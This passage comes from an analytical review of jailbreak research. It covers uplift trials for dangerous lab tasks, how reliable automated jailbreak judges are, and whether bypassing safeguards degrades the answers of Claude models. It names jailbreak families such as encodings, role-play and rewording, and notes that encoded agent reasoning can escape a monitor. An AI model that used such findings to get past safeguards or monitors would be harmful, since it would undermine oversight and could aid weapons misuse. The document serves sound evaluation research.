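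On the easiest attack, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For participants with technical skills, the gain was 5 points. Most of the novices' advantage appeared in the first questions, so the models may have helped people get started more than they helped them finish.

These models had safeguards, and half of the participants who used AI ran into refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more further messages. Zhang and colleagues also left the safeguards on, but 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The two studies used different tasks and counted differently, so these figures don't show which safeguards were stronger.

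None of these results measures the uplift from a jailbreak. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people who have only ordinary tools and the guarded model with people who also have the jailbreak. A third group with an unguarded model would show how much the jailbreak reduced the model's usefulness to them.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying result from AISI's unpublished internal studies, which found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. This result is difficult to weigh against the trial by Hong and colleagues without the success rate of a comparison group.

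### Objections to relying on trials

Trials are slow. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors writes that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since one well-known set of biology questions cost even more than the trial.

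The results also age quickly. In medical research on language models, the median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old and the median preprint tested one that was three months old, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Hong and colleagues' null result may already be out of date, since they used models from mid-2025 and Rodriguez and colleagues report more accurate advice from a 2026 model.

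The METR post suggests running trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a new model's scores on standard tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. There is little data for fitting the formula, because the nine public evaluations they list used different tasks and four give no uplift figure.

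Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they use harmless tasks that resemble one and assume that the results apply to real attacks. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

A null result for novices is weak evidence about experts. Someone with training can spot a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and use a partial answer that would leave a beginner stuck. Novices did gain more in the RAND trial, but that gain came from the easiest attack, where skilled people may have had less room to improve. Trials with experts are harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and because, according to the METR post, success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

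Finally, uplift differs from risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because most people who could do more harm still wouldn't try.

### Where expert grading fits

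Researchers can ask specialists whether an answer would work, which is a middle option between scoring text and running a trial. Specialists can catch errors that sound convincing, and they can grade a new model's answers in far less time than a trial takes. Google, for example, had experts judge whether its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions accurately.

Specialists can also grade work that people produce with and without a model. This measures uplift on a written plan, but not on the task itself.

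| Method | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score for the text | The answer is detailed and convincing | Whether it is correct |
| Expert grade for the model's answer | The answer would probably work in competent hands | Whether the user could follow it or find it elsewhere |
| Expert grades for plans written with and without the model | People write better plans with the model | Whether they could carry them out |
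| Trial of the task itself | People do better with the model | Whether this holds for other people, newer models and the real task |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cheaper version of this. A language model grades written laboratory procedures from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. To check the grades, AISI tried some of the procedures in a laboratory. In a separate comparison, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for one virus-related task, compared with a group that had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the success rate rather than 4.7 times.

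Even so, the gain is much larger than any Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. The tasks and participants differed, but part of the gap is probably because writing a procedure with a model's help is much easier than carrying one out.

Expert grades have weaknesses too. Vaccaro and colleagues note that biosecurity specialists disagree considerably about how much risk AI adds. An expert may also fill in a missing step without noticing, and so pass an answer that a novice couldn't use.

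## Can automated judges tell a useful answer from a plausible one?

Specialists are scarce and trials take months, so most published scores for jailbreaks come from automated judges. These judges are fairly good at rejecting refusals and empty answers in ordinary samples, but much worse at rejecting answers that are detailed, fluent and wrong. The usual way of validating them can hide this weakness.

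Two judges may disagree because they define success differently, as when one accepts a partial recipe and the other requires a complete one. Judges with the same definition can also disagree because one of them made an error. Better judges would make fewer errors, but they would still disagree if their definitions differed.

### Where the definitions come from

Researchers often don't choose a definition of harm. Wan and colleagues searched six publication venues for work on red-teaming language models, found 433 papers, and read the 76 that fitted their criteria. Of these, 23 gave no definition of harm, 18 left it to the model that did the judging, 23 took one from earlier work, and five developed their own (a paper could fall into more than one group).

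Many of these papers therefore rely on the judge for the definition. About half used a trained classifier, nearly half used a general-purpose language model, and only 13 used human annotators. Some gave the judge model a long list of rules, while others just told it to rate harm from 1 to 5. These counts may not represent jailbreak research as a whole, because the search used the term "red teaming" and would have missed papers that use other words.

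GuidedBench (Huang et al.) found that the judging systems in 37 jailbreak studies had no criteria specific to each question. With only a general rule such as "the response must be specific", a judge has no instruction to check that a bread recipe includes an oven temperature.

### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving the same responses to eight judges from the papers they had reviewed: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. They had also labelled 1,040 responses by hand, all from one attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

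All eight judges rejected 918 of these responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human labeller counted as successes. The judges therefore agreed on 89% of responses but disagreed on most of the ones that determine the attack success rate (ASR).

Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often on both:

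| Judge | ASR on Llama 2 | ASR on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labeller | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. The moderation tool wrongly counted 34 Llama 3 responses as successes, 32 of which contained refusal phrases. The tool is given only the response, so it may flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Counting a refusal as a success is an error under any sensible definition. The tool also missed 35 successes across the two models, 23 of them misinformation. It has no category for misinformation, so those 23 misses look more like a difference in definition.

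Some of the variation in attack success rate (ASR) came only from the cutoff for success. One judge scored every response from 1 to 5. With the same scores, the ASR is 4.6% if a 3 or higher counts as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 counts.

### Six judges with the same model behind them

Measuring errors requires human labels to compare the judges with. Three numbers are useful here:

- Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. Many papers call it recall.
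- The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge accepts.
- Precision is the share of the accepted responses that are real successes.

Mu compared six judges on two existing sets of labelled responses. The first, a set of 400 that Chu and colleagues built to test JADES, includes refusals. The second, the JailMeter set of 330, is harder because it leaves out obvious refusals. Five of the judges ran on the same uncensored Qwen model, so that differences in their results would come from their methods. The HarmBench classifier can't use another model, so it ran as released.

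JADES did best on both sets. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the first and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public test set, uses a single overall verdict from a model. On the harder set, its accuracy was 85.5% but its precision was 64.7%. The published figures imply that 30 of the 85 responses it accepted were failures.

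Mu suggests that JADES and StrongREJECT did well because they break the judgment into parts. This may be true, but JailMeter also breaks it into parts, in more steps than StrongREJECT, and it wasn't in the top two even on the responses its own designers had collected.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues reported 97.27% accuracy for JailMeter on those same 330 responses. JailMeter can't have scored above 93.0% in Mu's test, because StrongREJECT ranked second with that score. JADES also dropped, from the 98.5% its designers reported on their own 400 responses to 92.3% in Mu's test.

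The change of model probably explains part of both drops. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on GPT-4o-mini, it found 25.7% of the successes in the JailMeter set, and they attributed the low rate to its abstract criteria. Mu's figures imply that it found about 89% of them when run on the Qwen model. The criteria were much the same in both runs, so they are unlikely to be the main problem, though the cutoff for a success may also have differed. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to a method and the model running it, and may be a poor guide to the same method's accuracy on another model.

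Mu's comparison is the work of one person and is limited to English responses from models released in 2024 or earlier. The designers of two of the competing judges made the two datasets, which could favour those judges, although JADES also performed best on its rival's data. Some apparent errors may be ambiguous cases, because the three people who labelled the 400 responses didn't always agree. Their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

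### The same classifier on different responses

The HarmBench classifier never changes, so if its results differ between studies, the cause must be mostly in the responses or the human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested it on 596 labelled responses, and two of the studies above also tested it:

| Study | Responses | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
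| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 596 | 90.1% | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 330 | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 | 97.4% | 82% | 56% |

I calculated the last row from Wan and colleagues' published counts. It has the highest accuracy despite the lowest sensitivity, because about 95% of their responses were failures and most were easy to reject. In the JailMeter set, almost half the responses that the classifier accepted were failures. The labellers required a complete answer, which the classifier doesn't.

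Other judges make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also tested three small general-purpose models as judges, with sensitivities of 6%, 17% and 65%. A researcher who used the worst of them would conclude that almost every attack fails. By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, against human labels and found that it counted many refusals as compliance but rarely made the opposite mistake.

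Newer judges still disagree about how often attacks succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test that spreads each jailbreak over several turns, applied two safety judges released in 2025 to the same attacks. For two of the target models, the attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 30%.

### How small error rates distort a success rate

Let p be the true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The rate that the judge reports, R, is

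R = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The first term counts real successes that the judge accepts, and the second counts failures that it accepts by mistake. Suppose a jailbreak really works on 5% of prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. The reported rate is

R = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0475 + 0.095 = 14.25%

The reported rate is nearly three times the true rate, and two-thirds of the reported successes are false. If the jailbreak worked on half the prompts, the same judge would report a success rate of 52.5%, and about one in ten reported successes would be false. The share of reported successes that are false therefore rises as the safeguard improves.

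These mistakes also make improvements look smaller than they are. If the developer strengthens the safeguard so that the true rate falls by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%, the reported rate falls by only about a quarter, from 14.25% to 10.85%.

When s and f are known, a researcher can recover the true rate:

p = (R − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, this gives a corrected rate of (0.1425 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 5%. But the result depends heavily on f. Assuming f is 8% gives 7.2%, and assuming it is 12% gives 2.7%. The HarmBench classifier's results suggest that a figure for f from someone else's dataset could easily be wrong by more than two percentage points.

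Repeated attempts are an even bigger problem. If a judge wrongly accepts 4% of failures, and an attack makes 25 attempts at a prompt that all fail, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 64%

The true figure may be lower, because this assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. A model's failed answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a judge that rejects one will often reject the rest. Still, 4% is about the false positive rate of the best judge on Mu's harder set. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 25 independent attempts, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about 0.2%.

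### Judging the results of a large search

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied this problem by running five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. One attack tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt and looks for a response that a judge accepts. Another feeds a judge's scores back into the search, so it can exploit the judge's mistakes.

The researchers scored the responses with the small trained version of StrongREJECT and kept only those above 0.5. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the responses (about 22%) were harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and non-harmful responses. People regarded the rest as refusals or evasions, even though StrongREJECT had accepted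 them.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. Their accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. For plain requests, sent repeatedly without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from one Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

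Moving the cutoff didn't help much. For one judge, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful response got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This rate would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. On responses from the Llama model, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Judges were right over 90% of the time in Mu's comparison but about half the time here, probably mainly because of how the researchers selected the responses. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A judge accepts 95 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 95 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so it is right about 99% of the time. If a second judge that makes the same decisions is given only the 190 accepted responses, it will accept all of them and be right half the time.

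Different automated judges often make the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. A majority vote among judges therefore offers limited protection against these errors.

I think the coin-flip comparison exaggerates how unreliable judges are on an ordinary sample of responses. But when an attack searches until a judge marks a response as successful, the selected responses are the right ones to study, because those are the ones counted in the published success rate.

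The paper proposes several remedies. One is to multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision. In the researchers' example, the attack with thousands of random variations had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. But they labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had accepted, so they couldn't estimate how many successes it had missed. For single responses, the full correction is

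true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity

If a judge's precision and sensitivity are both 50%, its false positives and false negatives cancel out, and the reported rate is correct. Multiplying that rate by precision alone would wrongly halve it.

Testers can also require several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. In the earlier example of 25 failed attempts and a 4% false positive rate, requiring three lowers the chance of wrongly recording a success from 64% to about 8%. However, a tester who requires three may overlook a jailbreak that works only rarely.

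The researchers also published a set of the 41 requests that judges handled best. Using only these raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as both 53% and 57%. The scores become more reliable, but the test covers less. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the researchers suggest, a test made of easy cases could leave out much of the propaganda. The researchers also released 971 difficult responses for people who build judges. At most one of the four judges had classified each response correctly.

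### Fluent answers with wrong facts

The raters in that study assessed whether the model complied, and they counted a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail. Therefore, they did not count a willing answer as a false positive just because it was factually wrong.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) also tried to remove these cases in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*. Their judge, BabyBLUE, starts with verdicts from the HarmBench classifier and an uncensored model. It then checks whether the text is coherent and uses the details in the request. Finally, it tests whether the answer would work by running any code in an isolated environment and comparing technical answers with expert-written references. If it has no reference, it relies on what the uncensored model learned in training.

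BabyBLUE was applied to 100 requests written or revised to make such errors easier to detect. Automated rewording attacks on Vicuna-7B had a success rate of 74% when judged by matching refusal phrases, 50% by the HarmBench classifier and 28% by BabyBLUE. For a small Llama 2 model, the rates were 29%, 12% and 4%.

A lower rate isn't necessarily more accurate, so human experts reviewed 200 responses and found 90 of them harmful:

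| Judge | Responses accepted | Of which wrongly accepted | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 95 | 55 | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| HarmBench | 110 | 40 | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 11 | 86.1% | 75.6% |

BabyBLUE removed most of HarmBench's false positives and missed only two more real successes than HarmBench did. These figures do not isolate factual errors, because BabyBLUE also rejects incoherent and off-topic answers. They are also dated, since all the target models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may well make fewer factual mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to notice.

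In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether models know the facts that a harmful answer would need. They wrote questions about drugs, weapons and financial fraud and put them to four models without a jailbreak. In open answers, the models produced on average 17% to 28% of the expected keywords. They were right on 62% to 67% of true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, which a model had to answer correctly in three different orders, they scored 41% to 62%.

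In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged that jailbreaks had drawn harmful answers to nearly every request in AdvBench. Yan and colleagues conclude that many of those answers were probably invented. This is plausible, but the two results come from different models and different questions. The answer key may also be unreliable, since some of it came from underground forums, and a model could lose points for a correct answer that contradicts a bad source. Counting keywords penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

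Yan and colleagues also tested the judges directly. They took 50 hand-written pairs of questions and harmful answers and replaced a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the facts with false ones, but kept the malicious tone. A judge that assessed the content should accept fewer answers as more of the facts become false. They found that the judges tended to rely on harmful-sounding language instead.

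This weakness is unsurprising, because a judge with no reference or tools has to check facts from memory and may have learned the same misconceptions as the target model. Even with references, judging can fail if answers get credit only for including certain points, as they did under the rubrics based on a helpful-only model's answers.

### Labels from people who can't check the answer

Nearly all these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct. A labeler without specialist knowledge can see that a response is a refusal, is off topic or lacks details, but usually can't tell whether a temperature in a chemical procedure is right. Several labelers with the same gap in their knowledge may agree and all be wrong.

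Suppose non-experts label 100 technical answers as successful, but 30 of them contain a fatal mistake. A judge that accepts all 100 will match the labels perfectly. A better judge that rejects the 30 flawed answers will appear to have a sensitivity of 70%, so researchers who validate against these labels would choose the worse judge.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) handles this more carefully than most. Team members with experience in red-teaming, but not in the subjects covered, labelled 600 responses. For prompts that require deep technical detail, they counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant, actionable guidance and was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. They didn't claim to know whether the answer was correct.

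Three automated judges working together agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time and had a false positive rate of 2.3%. But they missed 33% of the labelled successes in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. The judges may have been too strict about biology, or they may have detected faults that the labellers couldn't see. Finding out which would require labels from a biologist.

Human standards can also change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* counts a response that attempts a harmful request as harmful compliance, even if it helps little. The researchers added this rule after the first round of labelling. The rule is reasonable for measuring whether a safeguard failed, but a judge can match it without being able to recognise useful answers.

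Non-expert labels are therefore a sound reference for refusal, relevance and level of detail. For correctness, specialists also need to check at least a sample of the answers that the judge accepted and some that it rejected.

### What judges can be trusted with

Judges can reliably detect large differences between attacks. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables refusal inside the model, and all eight of their judges rated it more successful than the attack based on altered prompts, with gaps ranging from 58 to 91 percentage points. The contradictory results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 suggest that judges are less reliable when two models differ by only three or four points.

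Automated judges can also reduce the number of responses people have to read. In an ordinary sample, most failures are refusals or empty answers, and a decent judge can remove most of these. People should still read some of the rejected responses, particularly if the judge is a small model.

To measure the success rate accurately, researchers should label a random sample of both accepted and rejected responses from their own experiment and use it to estimate the judge's errors. Even a false positive rate of 2.3% is high when the model being tested is very robust. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge finds 80% of the successes, about three-quarters of the responses it accepts will be false positives.

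I would trust a judge on correctness only when it can check the answer against something outside its own memory, such as a program it can run or a reference that a specialist has verified. Otherwise, a specialist should read the answer before anyone claims that the model gave real help.

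## Do answers get worse when a filter is bypassed?

Exam questions with an answer key avoid most of the problems with judges, because a program only has to check whether the model picked the right option. Researchers who used them to measure how much jailbreaks degrade answers still reached different conclusions. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at avoiding refusals tended to lower accuracy the most. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 92%, and larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. In January 2026, Cunningham, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

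Four months later Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, found that the loss in answer quality shrinks as models improve. With their best model, it almost disappeared on most tests. If that holds generally, developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five Claude models

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks. Some came from people who had reported them to Anthropic for a reward, some from expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and the rest from published research. Nineteen encode the request, and the other nine use methods such as role-play or false instructions. Each is a fixed template that a program can apply to any question.

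The questions came from five multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, the biology part of WMDP mostly tests recall, and VCT covers virology. ProtocolQA asks about laboratory procedures, and CloningScenarios asks about long, multi-step plans for copying DNA. The researchers tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested Opus 4.6 again with its thinking setting at maximum, which lets it reason at length before answering.

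An attacker can also choose how to ask the question inside a jailbreak. The researchers therefore tried ten prompting strategies with every jailbreak, such as asking the model to answer directly, criticise its own reasoning, or decode the text first. They kept the highest accuracy for each combination of model, jailbreak and test. No strategy was the most accurate in more than about a fifth of the 840 combinations, so testing only one would have underestimated the accuracy an attacker could get.

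Here are the results for the weakest and strongest configurations, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks:

| Test | Haiku 4.5: plain → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: plain → jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP biology | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
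| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Based on the published accuracies, average losses were about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without the thinking setting. Most of the reduction in losses therefore came from better models rather than extra thinking. But on GPQA Diamond, thinking reduced Opus 4.6's loss from 17.5% to 5.5%.

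With maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored the non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Someone who jailbreaks a new model may therefore get better answers than an ordinary customer gets from an older one.

Each model's average combines many jailbreaks that lowered answer quality very little with some that lowered it a great deal. A few complicated encodings remained hard for every model, while simple ones barely lowered the quality of the stronger models' answers.

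### Relative and absolute losses

The losses of 33.1% and 7.7% are percentages of each model's accuracy without a jailbreak. In percentage points, the average loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 baking questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60 with one, while another falls from 40 to 20. Both lose 20 percentage points, but the first loses 25% of its accuracy and the second loses 50%.

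Absolute and relative losses in accuracy can rank models differently. On CloningScenarios, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 23.8 percentage points and Haiku 4.5 lost 17.9, but Haiku's relative loss was larger. Thinking raised Opus 4.6's jailbroken accuracy on this test from 62.7% to 73.2%, but its relative loss also rose, from 17.3% to 24.5%, because its accuracy without a jailbreak rose even more. An attacker would still prefer the version with the larger loss, because its answers are more accurate.

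CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% average. Without it, the average would be 3.5%. All the plain accuracies on this test are multiples of 1/33, so it probably has only 33 questions. If Opus had answered two fewer of them correctly without a jailbreak, its loss would have been 19.5% instead of 24.5%. The average for the best model is therefore rather uncertain, though small in either case.

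Guessing makes the weaker model's loss look smaller than it is. A model could score 25% on WMDP by guessing. Haiku lost 47% of its score above that level, and Opus lost 3%.

### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

The scoring method is an obvious suspect. If the jailbroken model got the best of ten attempts and the plain model got only one, the losses would look much too small. The appendix by Zhu and colleagues rules this out. Their formula is

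relative loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak) / (best accuracy without it)

and both parts use the same ten strategies. The published baselines also match the best of the ten results for each model. This choice matters a great deal. When asked for a direct answer, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored only 59.1% on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak. Against that baseline, the average jailbroken score of 87.3% would have looked like an improvement of almost half.

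Keeping the best of ten could still favour stronger models. The strategy that most often ranked first was asking directly for the answer for the two weakest models, and asking the model to decode the text before answering for Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Stronger models can follow that instruction but weaker ones often can't, so using a single fixed strategy might have shown a less steep decline.

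The treatment of refusals doesn't explain the smaller losses in 2026. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out when they calculated accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues counted them as wrong answers, which should have made their losses larger.

The difference in models is a better explanation. Nikolić and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Both studies included biology questions from WMDP, on which the largest Llama scored 82.8% before any jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the 2026 study, scored 82.2%. By this measure, the 2026 models were all about as capable as the largest Llama or more so. The loss could be roughly constant among weaker models and shrink with ability among stronger ones, which would make both findings right. But one recall test is a crude way to compare models, and the newer ones may differ more on tasks that need reasoning.

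The studies also used different attacks. The largest losses in 2025 came from automated rewording, which the 2026 study did not test. A fixed template leaves the question intact, even if it is hard to read, but rewording can change the question. Using a better target model does not fix this, because the model still answers the changed question.

This could also explain why larger models didn't help in 2025. In one of the two rewording attacks, GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts whichever model was attacked, so any mistakes it introduced would have affected the small and large Llama models alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues found that losses stayed similarly high for most attacks, not only for rewording.

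The two studies partly agree on attacks that leave the question unchanged. Nikolić and colleagues found that placing many examples before the request reduced accuracy only slightly. In the 2026 study, adding text found by gradient search barely reduced accuracy for any of the models.

The January 2026 result is also less of a contradiction than it looks. Cunningham, Sharma and colleagues tested only two jailbreaks, both of which split the request into pieces and disguised the answer. These jailbreaks caused losses of 56% and 34%. Sonnet 4, released at the same time as Opus 4, had a much lower average loss of 27% on the same test in the later study, but that average covers 28 jailbreaks, many of them much simpler.

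The evidence therefore suggests that stronger models cope better with requests that are hard to read, but may still give worse answers when the question itself has been damaged. To test this, researchers could run the fixed templates on the Llama models and the rewording attacks on current models.

### How a jailbreak might damage an answer

A model that can't decode an encoded question has little chance of answering it. Decoding was hard for earlier models, and *CipherBank* (2025), a test of 2,358 code-breaking problems, reports that even advanced ones scored no more than 45.14 on classical ciphers.

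Zhu and colleagues looked for the same problem in transcripts from three of their models on GPQA Diamond. Decoding success correlated with accuracy (0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. Differences in decoding ability are the best-supported explanation for why encodings reduce stronger models' performance less. They don't explain the results for the nine other jailbreaks, most of which lowered Haiku 4.5's performance substantially but lowered the larger models' performance by less than 10%.

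Failure to decode also doesn't explain why the loss depends on the task. With the 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.5 lost about 18% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond but only 7% on WMDP. Across all models, the losses were 21.8% and 12.0%. Part of this gap may be because GPQA questions produce longer encoded prompts, which give a model more chances to make a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak may use up some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then carry over from one step to the next. They measured how much reasoning raised accuracy on each test without a jailbreak, and found a gain of about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between this gain and the loss from jailbreaks was 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 it was only 0.30, perhaps because Haiku often failed before it could start to reason.

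These correlations rest on only five tests, and some comparisons between tests don't fit the pattern. Reasoning helped more on ProtocolQA than on WMDP, but the average losses were about the same. Reasoning helped less on CloningScenarios than on GPQA Diamond, but the average loss was larger. The researchers didn't test the mechanism directly and call the pattern suggestive.

Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment that makes the idea more plausible. Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in it. The 2025 finding that harder maths problems didn't lead to larger losses doesn't necessarily count against the idea, because harder questions don't always need more reasoning. An easy word problem can take several steps, while recalling an obscure fact takes none.

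Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and 0.41 on CloningScenarios, where the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens and prompts were so long that further text made less difference. The relationship held separately among the encodings and among the other jailbreaks. How unusual the text was, as measured by a model, did not predict the loss of accuracy.

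Longer jailbreaks are usually more complicated, so the correlation can't show that length itself makes answers worse. In an experiment without jailbreaks, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, coding and other questions. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could find all the relevant information. Length alone can therefore make answers worse, though some of the loss from a jailbreak probably comes from having to decode the request.

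That experiment also suggests a remedy, since models did better when they recited the relevant text before solving the problem. This may be why Opus 4.6 got its best scores on the plain versions of GPQA Diamond and CloningScenarios with the strategy that asks a model to decode the text first. There was nothing to decode, but the strategy also tells the model to restate the question.

### Losses on longer tasks

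Most of the 2026 results come from single exam questions. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, searches the web and hands parts of the work to other copies of itself. They gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks and tested nine of the jailbreaks. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average with one, a relative drop of 40.0%.

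The losses ranged from 1.7% for one simple encoding to 75.6% for a jailbreak that doesn't rely on encoding. Every other jailbreak caused a loss of at least 10%. Refusals are unlikely to explain these losses in a helpful-only model.

But the 40% figure depends on how the researchers adapted the jailbreaks. With the ordinary templates, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest in plain text, where a monitor could catch it, so the researchers told it to keep working in encoded text. It did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the encoding. A skilled attacker might find a method that hurts performance less, and an agent that used encoded text throughout might perform even worse.

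Small losses can also add up over a long task. Suppose a task needs 20 correct answers in a row. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete the task about 12% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy by 7.7%, to about 83%, the completion rate falls to about 2.5%. In real tasks, a person or an agent can usually notice a mistake and try again, but a small loss on exam questions can still become a larger loss on a project.

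Results on other models are inconclusive. Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a 2024 test of agents on harmful tasks, showed little loss of ability in jailbroken models, but its designers tried only one jailbreak.

### How far the 2026 findings reach

Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but they tested only Claude models. No one appears to have published a direct replication on another model family. The earlier experiments with Llama and GPT-4o don't settle the question, because they used older models and mostly different attacks.

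Anthropic was testing its own products. The researchers withheld the full jailbreak templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, though they could run a similar one on the same models. The result at least doesn't flatter the company, since it weakens an argument Anthropic had used to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

All the questions were harmless, and the researchers assume that the losses would be similar for harmful ones. Multiple-choice questions may understate the losses because the model only has to name a letter, whereas an attacker who wants long instructions may need all of them in code to get past an output classifier.

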